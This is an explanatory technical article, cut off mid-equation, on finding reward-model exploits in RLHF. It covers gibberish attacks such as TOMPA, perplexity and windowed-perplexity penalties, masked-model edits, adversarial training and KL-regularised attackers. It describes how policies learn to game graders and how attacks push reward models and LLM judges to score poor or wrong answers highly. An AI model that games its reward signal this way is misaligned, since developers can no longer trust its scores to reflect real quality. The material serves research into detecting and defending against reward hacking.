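# Restricting the search for reward exploits to fluent, policy-like outputs

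## What is a reward exploit, and why keep the search for one fluent?

A reward exploit is a language model's response that earns a high score from an automated grader even though a careful person would rate it poorly. The grader is usually a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers use that number to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, so the model can learn to exploit the grader's errors. To find these errors, developers can attack the reward model before training against it.

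Unrestricted attacks often return gibberish that the reward model scores highly. The high score is a real error, but a language model in an ordinary training run would almost never write such text, so a developer learns little from it about what training will do. Researchers therefore restrict the search to fluent text that the model could plausibly produce during training. This helps only if the remaining exploits are the ones that training later finds, and it does harm if it excludes others that matter.

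### From human preferences to a training signal

Most work on exploits concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a language model trained to predict text. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and people mark which response they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which then takes the place of the human judges and can score far more responses than anyone could read.

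The scores usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r̂(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The formula gives the probability that a person prefers y to another response y′ as

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′)])).

Only the difference between two scores matters. Equal scores correspond to a 50% chance that either response is preferred, a gap of one point to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a gap of three points to a 95% chance. Developers build the reward model from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten open-weight reward models and found that some of the starting model's biases carry over into the scores.

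The policy is the language model that developers train to raise the score. In each training step, the policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring responses more probable. The reference model, written π0, is a fixed model whose outputs define "normal" text. It is usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Many training algorithms subtract a penalty when the policy drifts from π0, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different.

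Developers want good responses, and the reward model's score is only a proxy for that. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) formally distinguishes a gold reward, which encodes human preferences and which nobody observes directly, from a proxy reward, which developers fit to a limited number of human comparisons. In experiments, a better measure than the proxy has to stand in for the gold reward, such as a panel of people or a stronger model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a "gold-standard" reward model to supply the preference labels in place of humans. They could then optimise against the proxy and measure the gold score at every distance from the initial policy. Gold reward at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, then fell while the proxy reward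 kept rising.

Researchers call this over-optimisation. A policy is over-optimised once it goes past the point where gold reward stops rising. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised policy earns higher proxy reward even on new prompts, and the problem is that proxy reward is a flawed measure.

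### Exploits, and two aims of a search

An exploit is a response, or a kind of response, with high proxy reward and low gold reward, however the text looks. Lambert's two examples are verbose, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that raise the score because of some artefact in the reward model's training.

Readable exploits can be severe. *Reward Under Attack*, an analysis of reward models that grade mathematical reasoning step by step, describes a policy that learned to score almost perfectly while getting the mathematics right less than 4% of the time. Readable exploits can also be mild enough to escape notice for months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing use of goblin and gremlin metaphors to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In the company's audit, that signal scored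 outputs with a creature word above outputs for the same problem without one in 76.2% of datasets. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, but the habit also spread to responses without that personality. This is a borderline exploit because one goblin in one answer does no harm, and quality suffers only when the metaphors are repeated.

The goblins also show why it helps to look for exploits early. The fault was in the reward signal, and comparing scores with and without creature words would in principle have exposed it before any policy had trained on the signal, but nobody knew to try creature words. By the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and the company had to suppress the habit with an instruction in its coding tool's prompt. A search for exploits is a way to find candidates like these to test before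 they show up in training.

Attacking a reward model directly also saves compute. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems to study when cheating takes over, and these took about 9,000 GPU hours even though the models were small (0.6 and 4 billion parameters). An attack on a reward model needs no such series of runs, because the reward model stays frozen and only has to return scores. The exploits it finds can then be used in a defence. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a "Hacker" policy searches a frozen reward model for weaknesses while an "Auditor" learns to recognise exploitative responses from the reward model's internal activations.

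A developer may search for reward exploits for either of two reasons. The first is to find the worst input among all possible strings, meaning the one with the highest proxy reward and the lowest gold reward. This search concerns only the reward model. It matters when outsiders can feed text to the reward model, and it gives an upper bound on how wrong the model can be. The second reason is to predict which exploits a particular training run will find. That depends on π0, the training algorithm and the number of responses the run samples, and strings the policy will never write are irrelevant, however high they score.

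The same attack can give very different results under the two aims. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for short strings that make a language-model judge answer "Yes, correct" to a wrong solution. When a string replaced the whole response, at least one string from the collection fooled the judge on more than 90% of the wrong answers in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. When the researchers instead appended the strings to the wrong solution, the average rate was at most 23% on the judges from the Qwen and Gemma families. In a third test, they trained a policy against the judge without showing it the strings. They decline to interpret the replacement figure as the probability that a policy would produce an attack.

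SimHack is almost entirely about prediction, though it studies loopholes in coding environments rather than a learned reward model. Deng and colleagues know the loophole in advance and try to predict when the policy will start exploiting it. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses cheat. In their runs, the untrained policy's cheating rate was not enough to predict the onset. Some policies that cheated more at the start took much longer to reach it, while some that hardly cheated at all quickly found the loophole and amplified it. Even with the same starting policy, changing the order of problems, the learning rate or the number of responses per problem shifted the onset. So even a complete list of a grader's weaknesses would not show which ones a given run will reach, and the success of a predictive search depends on how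 much its list overlaps with the list from training.

### What a search without restrictions returns

The simplest search tries every possible response. A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or pieces of code from a fixed vocabulary, and a response can be a single token. Christian, Kirk and colleagues gave ten highly ranked open-source reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as the answer. There were about 128,000 tokens for the models descended from Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those descended from Gemma.

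For one small Gemma-based model the top answers were variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope", along with "felicity" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that strangers have inner lives as rich as one's own. A Llama-based model from the same developer put "freedom" first. Most of the answers that the reward model scores highest are not exploits, since "love" is a fair answer to the question. But the ranking is already a poor guide to what a policy writes. The most probable first tokens of fine-tuned language models were common openers such as "The" and "A", although the researchers add that a differently worded prompt might have brought these closer to the reward model's top answers.

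Scoring every possible response stops being feasible at two or three tokens. For longer responses, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps single tokens, using the reward model's gradients to predict which swaps will raise the score. For a prompt asking for the best thing ever, the search found a garbled greeting that ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scores +9.68. The researchers observe that many of these optimal strings are ungrammatical, and that this probably distinguishes the reward model from the language model that developers finally tune with it. Strings of programming tokens scored at the bottom of the scale, so nonsense doesn't score high in general, and a search has to find the particular strings that do.

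A much stronger search of this type is TOMPA, the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack, which Zhang, Huo and colleagues describe in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (first published in April 2026 and later revised). It uses reinforcement learning, as real training does, but deliberately takes the search out of natural language. The attacker is an ordinary language model that answers the prompt, producing its answer as a sequence of token numbers. A fixed mapping replaces each number with the number of some token in the reward model's vocabulary. Decoding the new sequence turns a fluent answer into gibberish, which the reward model then scores.

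Zhang and colleagues tried two mappings. In the identity mapping, the attacker and the reward model use different vocabularies but the numbers stay the same, so a number that stands for one word in the attacker's vocabulary stands for an unrelated fragment in the reward model's. In the random permutation, the two share a vocabulary, which the researchers shuffle once before training, using the same shuffle for every prompt.

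The attacker then trains on the scores with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It writes eight responses to each prompt. GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation, then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage. Because responses are compared only within their group, the attacker makes progress even when all eight score badly. Standard GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty weighted by β, which TOMPA sets to zero. Nothing then holds the attacker near its starting point, so after enough updates its answers need not be fluent in its own vocabulary either. The attack needs only the scores, not the reward model's parameters or gradients.

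The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked model on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The second target was a sister model built on Qwen3-8B. Training used 10,000 prompts from real user conversations. In the evaluation, the attacker generated eight responses to each of 100 other prompts, which covered factual questions, creative writing, matters of taste and requests for random choices. The attack success rate is the share of these 800 responses that score higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. As a control, the researchers scored sequences of 2,048 tokens drawn uniformly at random.

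| Response | Llama-based reward model: mean reward | Success rate | Qwen-based reward model: mean reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, identity mapping | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, random permutation | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 16-point gap between the identity mapping and GPT-5 on the Llama-based model corresponds to odds of about ten million to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. When a prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the random permutation's response scored +43.75, against +30.63 for GPT-5's story, even though it repeats strings such as "BrowserAnimationModule" and "Concat" between scraps of several languages. The success rate only compares two proxy scores, without a judge, so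 the claim that these are exploits depends on the text being visibly meaningless, and the printed samples leave little doubt that it is.

The random-token control shows that the reward model doesn't give high scores to just anything unfamiliar. The attacker's starting point supports this too. Before any training, the permuted answers on the Llama-based model averaged −18.15, and only nine of 800 (1.125%) beat the GPT-5 reference, so the attacker found the other high-scoring answers through optimisation.

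This is a strong result about the worst possible input, but its relevance to ordinary training is much less clear, partly because of how the attack is designed. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model samples, and an ordinary attacker samples sentences, so it gets feedback about sentences. The mapping gets around this limit by making the reward model score gibberish from the first step. There is no such mapping between a developer's real policy and the reward model.

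### How improbable is gibberish to a policy?

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. The surprisal of a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. A token with probability one half has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and a token with probability 10⁻⁴ has 9.2. Probabilities multiply along a text while surprisals add, so surprisal is more convenient for long texts. A text's perplexity is the exponential of its average surprisal per token.

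A specific string of 20 tokens, each with probability 10⁻⁴ under the policy at the point where it occurs, has probability (10⁻⁴)²⁰ = 10⁻⁸⁰, a total surprisal of 184 nats. The 325 runs behind SimHack sampled about 19.3 million responses in total. If each response had been a new chance to produce the string, the expected number of appearances would have been about 2 × 10⁻⁷³.

Real attack strings can be even less probable. Li and colleagues report perplexities of 10⁶ to 10⁸ for strings from gradient-based attacks, which they describe as text "that a real RL policy would never sample". Strings from their own search, which draws on a language model's next-token probabilities, have perplexities of 10⁰ to 10². A perplexity of 10⁶ corresponds to a typical probability of one in a million per token, which is lower than the one in 128,000 each token would have if drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of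 that size.

This arithmetic is easy to overrate, because any particular text is improbable. An ordinary 20-token sentence whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.3 has a probability of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, yet policies do write ordinary sentences. The relevant quantity is the combined probability of every response that would work as the same kind of exploit. If each string in a family had a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰, the family would need about 5 × 10⁷² members for one to turn up, on average, in 19.3 million responses. That is fewer than one in 10²⁹ of the roughly 10¹⁰² possible 20-token strings from a vocabulary of 128,000, so counting strings cannot settle whether a policy would produce such an exploit. The random-token controls give a little evidence on how common working strings are. None of the random sequences beat GPT-5 on the Llama-based model, while 1% did on the Qwen-based one. Even the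 1% rate applies only if a policy is already writing random tokens.

This argument doesn't apply to short exploits. A single token with probability 10⁻⁴ turns up about once in 10,000 responses, often enough for a training run to find it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) shows that such exploits exist. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, marked answers correct in up to 35% of cases when the response was only a punctuation mark such as a colon.

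The arithmetic also ignores that a policy changes as it trains. The SimHack runs averaged about 59,000 responses each. At a constant rate of one in a million, an exploit has about a 6% chance of appearing at least once in a run of that length. At one in a thousand, it appears dozens of times, and each appearance earns a high reward that makes the next more likely. If its rate doubled every few updates, nine doublings would take it from one in a thousand to more than half of all responses. Deng and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in runs where a rare cheat spread until it dominated.

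Training could in principle reach a long string through the same process in stages. Suppose that one odd token at the end of a good answer raises the score slightly. Training makes that ending common, and a second odd token then raises the score a little more. Eventually the policy produces a text that the original π0 would have given a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰, although no step along the way was improbable. This can happen only if the intermediate versions also raise the score.

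TOMPA offers some evidence that they may not. Zhang and colleagues truncated the finished responses from the identity mapping at 256-token intervals and scored the pieces on the Llama-based model. The shortest pieces had negative scores, every piece up to 1,792 tokens stayed below the GPT-5 average of +17.48, and the mean then jumped from about +7 to above +30 over the last 256 tokens. A policy in ordinary training starts with sensible answers. If those already score about as high as GPT-5's, a partial exploit at +7 scores below the others in its group, and GRPO makes it rarer. TOMPA's attacker had no sensible answers to compete with, since everything it wrote reached the reward model as gibberish. However, truncated copies of a finished exploit are not the versions that training would pass through, and the researchers ran the test for only one of the two mappings. Lambert's example of policies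 that repeat rare tokens also shows that ordinary training can reach some odd-looking text.

Whether training will reach an exploit depends on how much probability the policy gives to responses that use it, both at the start and as training proceeds. Researchers build a version of this condition into the search in three ways. The first is a perplexity penalty, which lowers each candidate's score by an amount that grows with its average surprisal under a language model. The second is a KL-regularised attacker, a language model trained to earn high proxy reward, much like TOMPA's attacker but without the mapping and with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The third is to generate the candidates with a language model, either by plain sampling or by instructing it to write answers that will fool the grader, so that the text is fluent from the start.

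## How does a perplexity penalty work, and what slips past it?

A perplexity penalty subtracts a multiple of a response's average surprisal, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, from the reward. For a response y of T tokens to a prompt x, the perplexity under the reference model π0 is

PPL(y | x) = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log π0(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})),

where the sum runs over all T tokens. A penalised search maximises

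J(y) = r̂(x, y) − λ · log PPL(y | x).

The weight λ converts nats into reward points. With λ = 0, the search is unrestricted, as in the TOMPA attack of Zhang and colleagues. With λ = 2, a response whose average surprisal is one nat higher than another's needs two more reward points for the same penalized score.

The right λ depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. At λ = 1, a text with a perplexity of 10⁶ loses about 14 points, because its average surprisal is 13.8 nats. TOMPA's highest-scoring gibberish averaged about 26 points more than GPT-5's answers, so if its perplexity were around 10⁶, it would still score higher than those answers after the penalty.

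### Where the penalty comes from

The penalty comes from attacks on text classifiers. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) distinguished two ways to keep an attack unobtrusive. A hard constraint rejects every candidate beyond a fixed limit, while a soft constraint adds a weighted penalty for violations to the objective. They used a soft constraint with one term for the text's surprisal under a language model and another for how far its meaning had moved from the original. In one test, they altered a news story about Turkey's accession talks until the classifier labeled it business instead of world news. With the surprisal term, the attack changed "European Commission" to "eurozone Union", while without it the altered story contained non-words such as "accessrage".

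Work on image classifiers suggests why such restricted attacks deserve separate study. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) examined whether adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier, stay on the data manifold. This is the set of images that the process behind the data could have produced, such as all plausible handwritten digits. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold almost at right angles. Examples that stayed on it were much harder to find, and their changes looked meaningful, such as an "8" losing its tail. The researchers argue that errors on these images are simply failures to generalise.

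High-reward gibberish is like the off-manifold images, and a fluent exploit is like the on-manifold ones. The parallel is loose because nobody can write down the manifold of text, and perplexity is only a stand-in for it. Stutz and colleagues count an altered image only if its true class has not changed, because otherwise the classifier may be right to change its prediction. That condition carries over well to reward exploits, since an edit that raises a response's reward by making the response better is not an exploit.

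Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, turned the penalty into a general search method. They used it for interpretability research, to find short texts that strongly activate a chosen neuron in a language model. The method works with any differentiable score, even one from a different model, as long as both models divide text into the same tokens. A reward model's score can therefore replace the neuron's activation.

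### One step of the search

The method keeps a population of eight 12-token texts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. With a reward model as the target, a single step would run as follows.

1. The reward model scores the eight texts, and the reference model supplies the surprisal of every token. Together they give J for each text.
2. The search computes the gradient of J with respect to the tokens. For each position and each entry in the vocabulary, this estimates how much J would change if that entry replaced the current token.
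3. At each position the search keeps the 512 most promising replacements. It then makes 32 variants of each text, each with one token swapped, which gives 256 candidates.
4. The gradient is only a rough guide, so both models evaluate all 256 candidates in full. For each of the eight values of λ, the search keeps the candidate with the highest J.

Suppose a token swap raises the reward by 0.8 points, but also raises the surprisal of the new token from 2 to 8 nats and that of the next token from 1 to 4. Total surprisal rises by 9 nats, or 0.75 per token over 12 tokens. The swap therefore improves J by about 0.4 at λ = 0.5 but lowers it by 0.7 at λ = 2. Because the same candidate can be kept under one weight and rejected under another, running the search with several weights for 300 steps produces texts ranging from fluent to garbled. Thompson and colleagues preferred several weights to one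 because the best weight varied with the target.

In one experiment, the score measured how strongly the language model Pythia-12B favoured "dog" as the next word. At a perplexity of 91, the highest-scoring text was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", which scored 0.97. At 341 it was "canine not running and shown by 1. >The", which scored 3.59. Raising the perplexity another 55-fold, to 18,840, added only one more point. Most of the gain came before the text became complete gibberish, although the text at 341 was not fluent either.

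Changing one token at a time can also trap the search. If a word is made of two tokens, changing either one alone produces a non-word with high surprisal, so the search may never reach a better word that needs both changes. Thompson and colleagues discard most of the population every 30 steps to escape such dead ends, but report that the method still often gets stuck.

### Hard cutoffs and masked-model proposals

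A hard cutoff removes the need to choose λ. The search looks for the highest-reward text whose average surprisal stays below a limit. Thompson and colleagues used 6 nats, a perplexity of about 400, because 12-token slices of ordinary text averaged 3.7 nats with a standard deviation of 1.1. The "canine not running" text passes at 5.8 nats, which shows how lenient a limit must be for short texts. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that perplexity varied so much among ordinary examples that any fixed filter threshold would have produced many false positives or false negatives.

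*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) accepted only texts between 3 and 9 nats, a range matched to human writing. It set a lower limit because very low values often mean that the text repeats one word. On a subset of examples, human fluency ratings agreed closely with the measure (correlation 0.94). But a penalised search can still return nonsense. In one task, the search had to rewrite a sentence in a story about a healthcare plan so that "rash" became a more likely next word than "sound". It used the medical sense of "rash" and produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache".

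Another way to restrict the search is to draw candidates from a masked language model, which learns to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. The search hides a word, takes the model's suggestions for that position, and uses the reward to choose among them. Several attacks on classifiers before 2021 worked this way. Graham and colleagues change several tokens at once by freezing those that contribute most to the score and having a masked model rewrite the rest. This helps the search escape dead ends caused by swapping one token at a time.

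If the search relies only on masked-model proposals, its objective doesn't measure the fluency of the finished text. Each replacement fits the surrounding words when the search makes it, but after a hundred replacements the text may be far from anything π0 would generate.

### How a long answer hides a short passage of gibberish

The penalty averages surprisal over the answer's tokens, so a single odd token has less effect in a longer answer. One extra nat of surprisal lowers the reward by λ/T, where λ is the penalty weight and T is the number of tokens. That reduction is about 33 times smaller in a 400-token answer than in a 12-token one.

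A fluent 400-token answer with an average surprisal of 1 nat per token has a perplexity of 2.7. If 20 consecutive tokens are replaced with gibberish at 10 nats each, and the other tokens stay as predictable as before, the total surprisal rises from 400 to 580 nats and the average to 1.45, but the perplexity rises only to about 4.3. At λ = 1 the penalty for the gibberish lowers the score by 0.45 points, so the gibberish still raises the score overall if it adds half a point of reward. Yet π0 is now about 10⁷⁸ times less likely to write the answer. Adv-RM, an attack that trains a policy to fool reward models, has found rewarded gibberish inside long answers.

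Windowed perplexity addresses this. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) gives the formula for a window of L tokens starting at position j:

PPL_j = exp(−(1/L) · Σ log π0(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1})), with i running from j to j + L − 1.

The filter slides the window along the text and compares the highest perplexity it finds with a threshold. In the example, a 20-token window over the gibberish has a perplexity of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, compared with 2.7 for a window elsewhere in the answer.

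*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tests both kinds of filter on strings meant to make chat models comply with harmful requests. It also tests an attacker that includes a perplexity penalty in its own search. With a weight of 0.1, the largest that left the attack effective, the attacker's strings almost always passed the whole-text filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. The filters also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts on average. A false alarm does less harm in a search than in a deployed product, since it removes only one candidate. But false alarms fall more often on text with rare names, code or quotations in other languages, which also produce local spikes in perplexity.

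Summing the surprisals without dividing by length also avoids dilution, because 20 unusual tokens then add the same amount to the penalty in a text of any length. Guo and colleagues could do this safely because their attack only replaces tokens, which keeps the length fixed. If the search can choose the length, a summed penalty favours short answers over long ones whatever their wording.

### Repetition, irrelevance and the wrong reference

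Windows don't catch text that is too predictable. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model assigns a high probability to its appearing again. Suppose the first 10 tokens of a 100-token response have a surprisal of 5 nats each, and the remaining 90, which repeat them, have a surprisal of 0.1 each. The perplexity is 1.8, lower than that of the fluent answer above. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a continuation made of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities in a small sample, and a well-formed text with the word "carrot" in an unusual place had the highest. Thompson and colleagues had to ban the target word from their texts because the search otherwise often repeated it.

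A lower limit on perplexity, like the one in ContextBench, makes sense because long texts sampled from a model have an average surprisal close to the model's own average uncertainty, so a text far below that level is also untypical. Other researchers penalise repetition directly. *FLRT* (2024) adds a penalty for each vocabulary entry that grows with the number of repeats to the power 1.5. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) proposes a score that divides the squared share of distinct word pairs by the logarithm of the perplexity, so a text needs both variety and fluency to score well. These corrections can be too strict for predicting training, because over-optimised policies do sometimes repeat themselves.

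Fluent text can also ignore the prompt. *LinkPrompt* (2024) generates natural-sounding phrases that fool a classifier on many inputs, even though the phrases are unrelated to those inputs. If a search measures perplexity without the prompt, an essay on gardening gets the same penalty whether the question was about roses or tax law. Conditioning on the prompt, as in the formula above, raises the penalty for changing the subject, but the increase falls mostly on the first few tokens. The rest of the essay is predictable from its own beginning, so averaging over all the tokens dilutes the increase.

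Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a fluent answer is correct. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) notes this about using perplexity to judge transmitted messages. This is not a problem in a search for exploits, because the target is a fluent wrong answer with a high reward, but someone still has to check whether the answers the search returns are correct.

The reference model also matters. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports perplexities under GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for personal narratives and for rewrites of them by newer models. The originals had a perplexity of 22.8, GPT-5.4's rewrites 17.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 21.8. These figures measure how predictable the texts are to GPT-2, and a policy of a different size and training would give different ones. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) cautions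 that a model's perplexity on its own output is not comparable in absolute terms with another model's. A developer who wants to predict training should therefore use the policy's own starting point as π0, though even that model becomes outdated as the policy trains.

The choice of reference model also depends on whether the aim is to find text that looks natural to people or to predict what the policy will write. FLRT reports that a penalised search returned low-perplexity strings that people found nonsensical, including one with a perplexity of 17.6 under Llama-2-7B. Averaging the penalty over two or three models made such strings much rarer, because few of them have low perplexity under several models at once. This helps if the text should look natural. But a policy samples from one model, so it might write a string that is probable only under that model, and the averaged penalty could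 discard that string. The string with a perplexity of 17.6 still averaged 2.9 nats of surprisal per token, though, so even Llama-2-7B would seldom have written it.

### What does readability cost the attacker?

A perplexity penalty would leave a search with few exploits to report if readable exploits were much harder to find than gibberish. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares readable and unreadable attacks on the same reward models. It neither uses a perplexity penalty nor measures perplexity, so its readable attack relies on masked-model proposals alone for readability.

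They took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one chosen and three rejected responses, and kept only prompts on which every reward model under test ranked the chosen response first. Three of their attacks edit a rejected response until it scores higher than the chosen one:

- character and word edits, which insert, delete, duplicate or swap characters or words;
- HotFlip swaps, which use gradients to replace tokens as in the search above, but without a fluency term;
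- masked-model swaps, which take replacements from the masked language model ModernBERT-large.

Each attack uses a beam search. For up to 512 steps, it makes 16 variants of each of its 16 current responses, scores all 256 candidates and keeps the best 16. Sentence injection instead inserts one unrelated sentence into the chosen response, and it succeeds if the score rises at all.

The main target was a reward model that the researchers built from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table gives the share of successful attacks, with the average number of steps in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 steps. The first row is the ordinary reward model, and the other rows are versions with adversarial training, at medium strength.

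| Reward model's training | Character and word edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Against character and word edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Against HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Against shifts in token vectors | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
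| Against sentence injection | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| For equal scores on paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined, without paraphrases | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Keeping the text readable did not make these reward models harder to attack. Against the ordinary reward model, masked-model swaps succeeded more often than HotFlip swaps and in about half the steps. Against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the main target of TOMPA, masked-model swaps succeeded on 93.7% of responses, compared with 88.0% for HotFlip. The advantage did not extend to a retriever, a scoring model that finds relevant passages for a search engine, where masked-model swaps needed 34 steps on average and HotFlip needed 16.

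The comparison may overstate the success of the readable attack, because some of its edits could improve the response. Tamber and colleagues suggest that single swaps may simply produce valid alternatives. The same concern applies to one of their longer examples, in which a response with instructions for building a generator of racial slurs outscored a refusal after 195 masked-model swaps to its later steps. The swaps added a warning that generating racist content is illegal, so the higher score is partly deserved. An attack counts as successful if the edited response outscores the chosen one, and nobody judged whether the edited response was still worse. The test therefore lacks an equivalent of Stutz and colleagues' condition that the true class must not change.

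The readable texts are also less natural than the method's name suggests. They are "much more readable" than the others, as Tamber and colleagues say, but the example still contains broken grammar and words that run together. Without a perplexity measurement, it is unclear how many would pass even a whole-text cutoff.

Sentence injection is closer to what a fluent policy might do, and it rarely worked. But the 2.33% success rate is for randomly chosen sentences, with no search. If every response had the same chance, trying 100 random sentences on each would find at least one that raised the score for about 90% of them. The successes probably cluster on some responses, so the true share would be lower.

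### Does defending against gibberish protect against readable attacks?

Tamber and colleagues hardened a reward model against edits by showing it slightly altered copies of its training responses and penalising it whenever a copy outscored the original. Training on HotFlip swaps, which make text unreadable, also protected against unreadable character and word edits, cutting their success rate from 93.3% to 73.7%. It barely reduced the success of masked-model swaps, which keep text readable and which no version was trained on. At the strongest setting of HotFlip training, HotFlip's own success rate fell to 42.0%, but masked-model swaps still succeeded 89.7% of the time, although they needed 140 steps instead of 49. A developer who tested only with gibberish would therefore greatly overestimate the reward model's safety against readable text.

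At medium strength, training on injected sentences almost eliminated sentence injection, while the other methods barely changed its success rate. The size of the attack budget also matters. Against a retriever strongly trained to resist character and word edits, those edits succeeded 9% of the time when the search had 64 candidates per step and 128 steps, but 78% of the time with the full 256 candidates and 512 steps. A search that finds few fluent exploits may therefore have stopped too early.

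The researchers then tested whether the hardened reward models led to better policies. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against three 8-billion-parameter reward models, one ordinary and two with the combined defence at medium and high strength, with KL penalties of 0.01 and 0.02. Policies trained against the hardened models tended to drift less from the reference model. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judge, compared the policies on 1,774 prompts. At the smaller KL penalty, it preferred the policy trained against the medium-strength reward model 46.3% of the time and the one trained against the ordinary model 42.6% of the time, with the rest ties. At the larger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The differences are statistically significant but small, about 0.1 points or less on a scale from −2 to 2.

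The policies drifted less and gave slightly better answers, as one would expect if they had found fewer exploits, but the experiment cannot show which exploits they avoided. The medium-strength reward model was also a little more accurate on ordinary preference tests (67.8% against 66.9%), which could explain part of its advantage. Accuracy is unlikely to explain all of it, because the high-strength model gained almost no accuracy (67.1%) and still produced policies that the judge liked about as much. In the attacks on the smaller reward model, masked-model swaps still succeeded 97.0% of the time against the combined defence. If the larger model was similarly vulnerable, the policies improved even though readable high-scoring edits were still available, which suggests that training did not reach many of the edits that the attack could find.

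## How does a KL-regularised attacker work, and what does its limit guarantee?

A KL-regularised attacker is penalised for how far its whole distribution of responses diverges from that of the reference model π0, whereas a perplexity penalty applies to one text at a time. The penalised objective has an exact solution, which shows what kind of exploit a given penalty weight favours.

### How far has the attacker moved?

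For a single prompt, the KL divergence of an attacker π from π0 is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π0(y)],

where the sum runs over every possible response y. Researchers usually report the average over many prompts.

The KL divergence equals the average total surprisal of the attacker's responses under π0, minus their average total surprisal under the attacker. If the attacker matches π0, the two averages are equal and the divergence is zero, even though any particular long response is extremely improbable. If the attacker always writes the same response, the second average is zero, and the divergence is that response's total surprisal under π0.

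The same calculation works when the attacker writes only responses of one kind, in the same relative proportions as π0 does. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of that kind's combined probability under π0, which is 6.9 nats for a kind that π0 writes once in a thousand responses and 69 nats for a kind with a combined probability of 10⁻³⁰.

The KL divergence sums surprisal over tokens instead of averaging it, so making an answer longer does not reduce the penalty for a passage of gibberish. The gibberish Zhang and colleagues found with TOMPA was about 2,000 tokens long. At a perplexity of 10⁶, an attacker that always wrote one such text would have a KL divergence of about 28,000 nats. At a weight of 0.01 points per nat, it would lose about 280 points, compared with 14 under the averaged penalty at λ = 1.

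### The optimal attacker

The attacker maximises

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β · KL(π‖π0),

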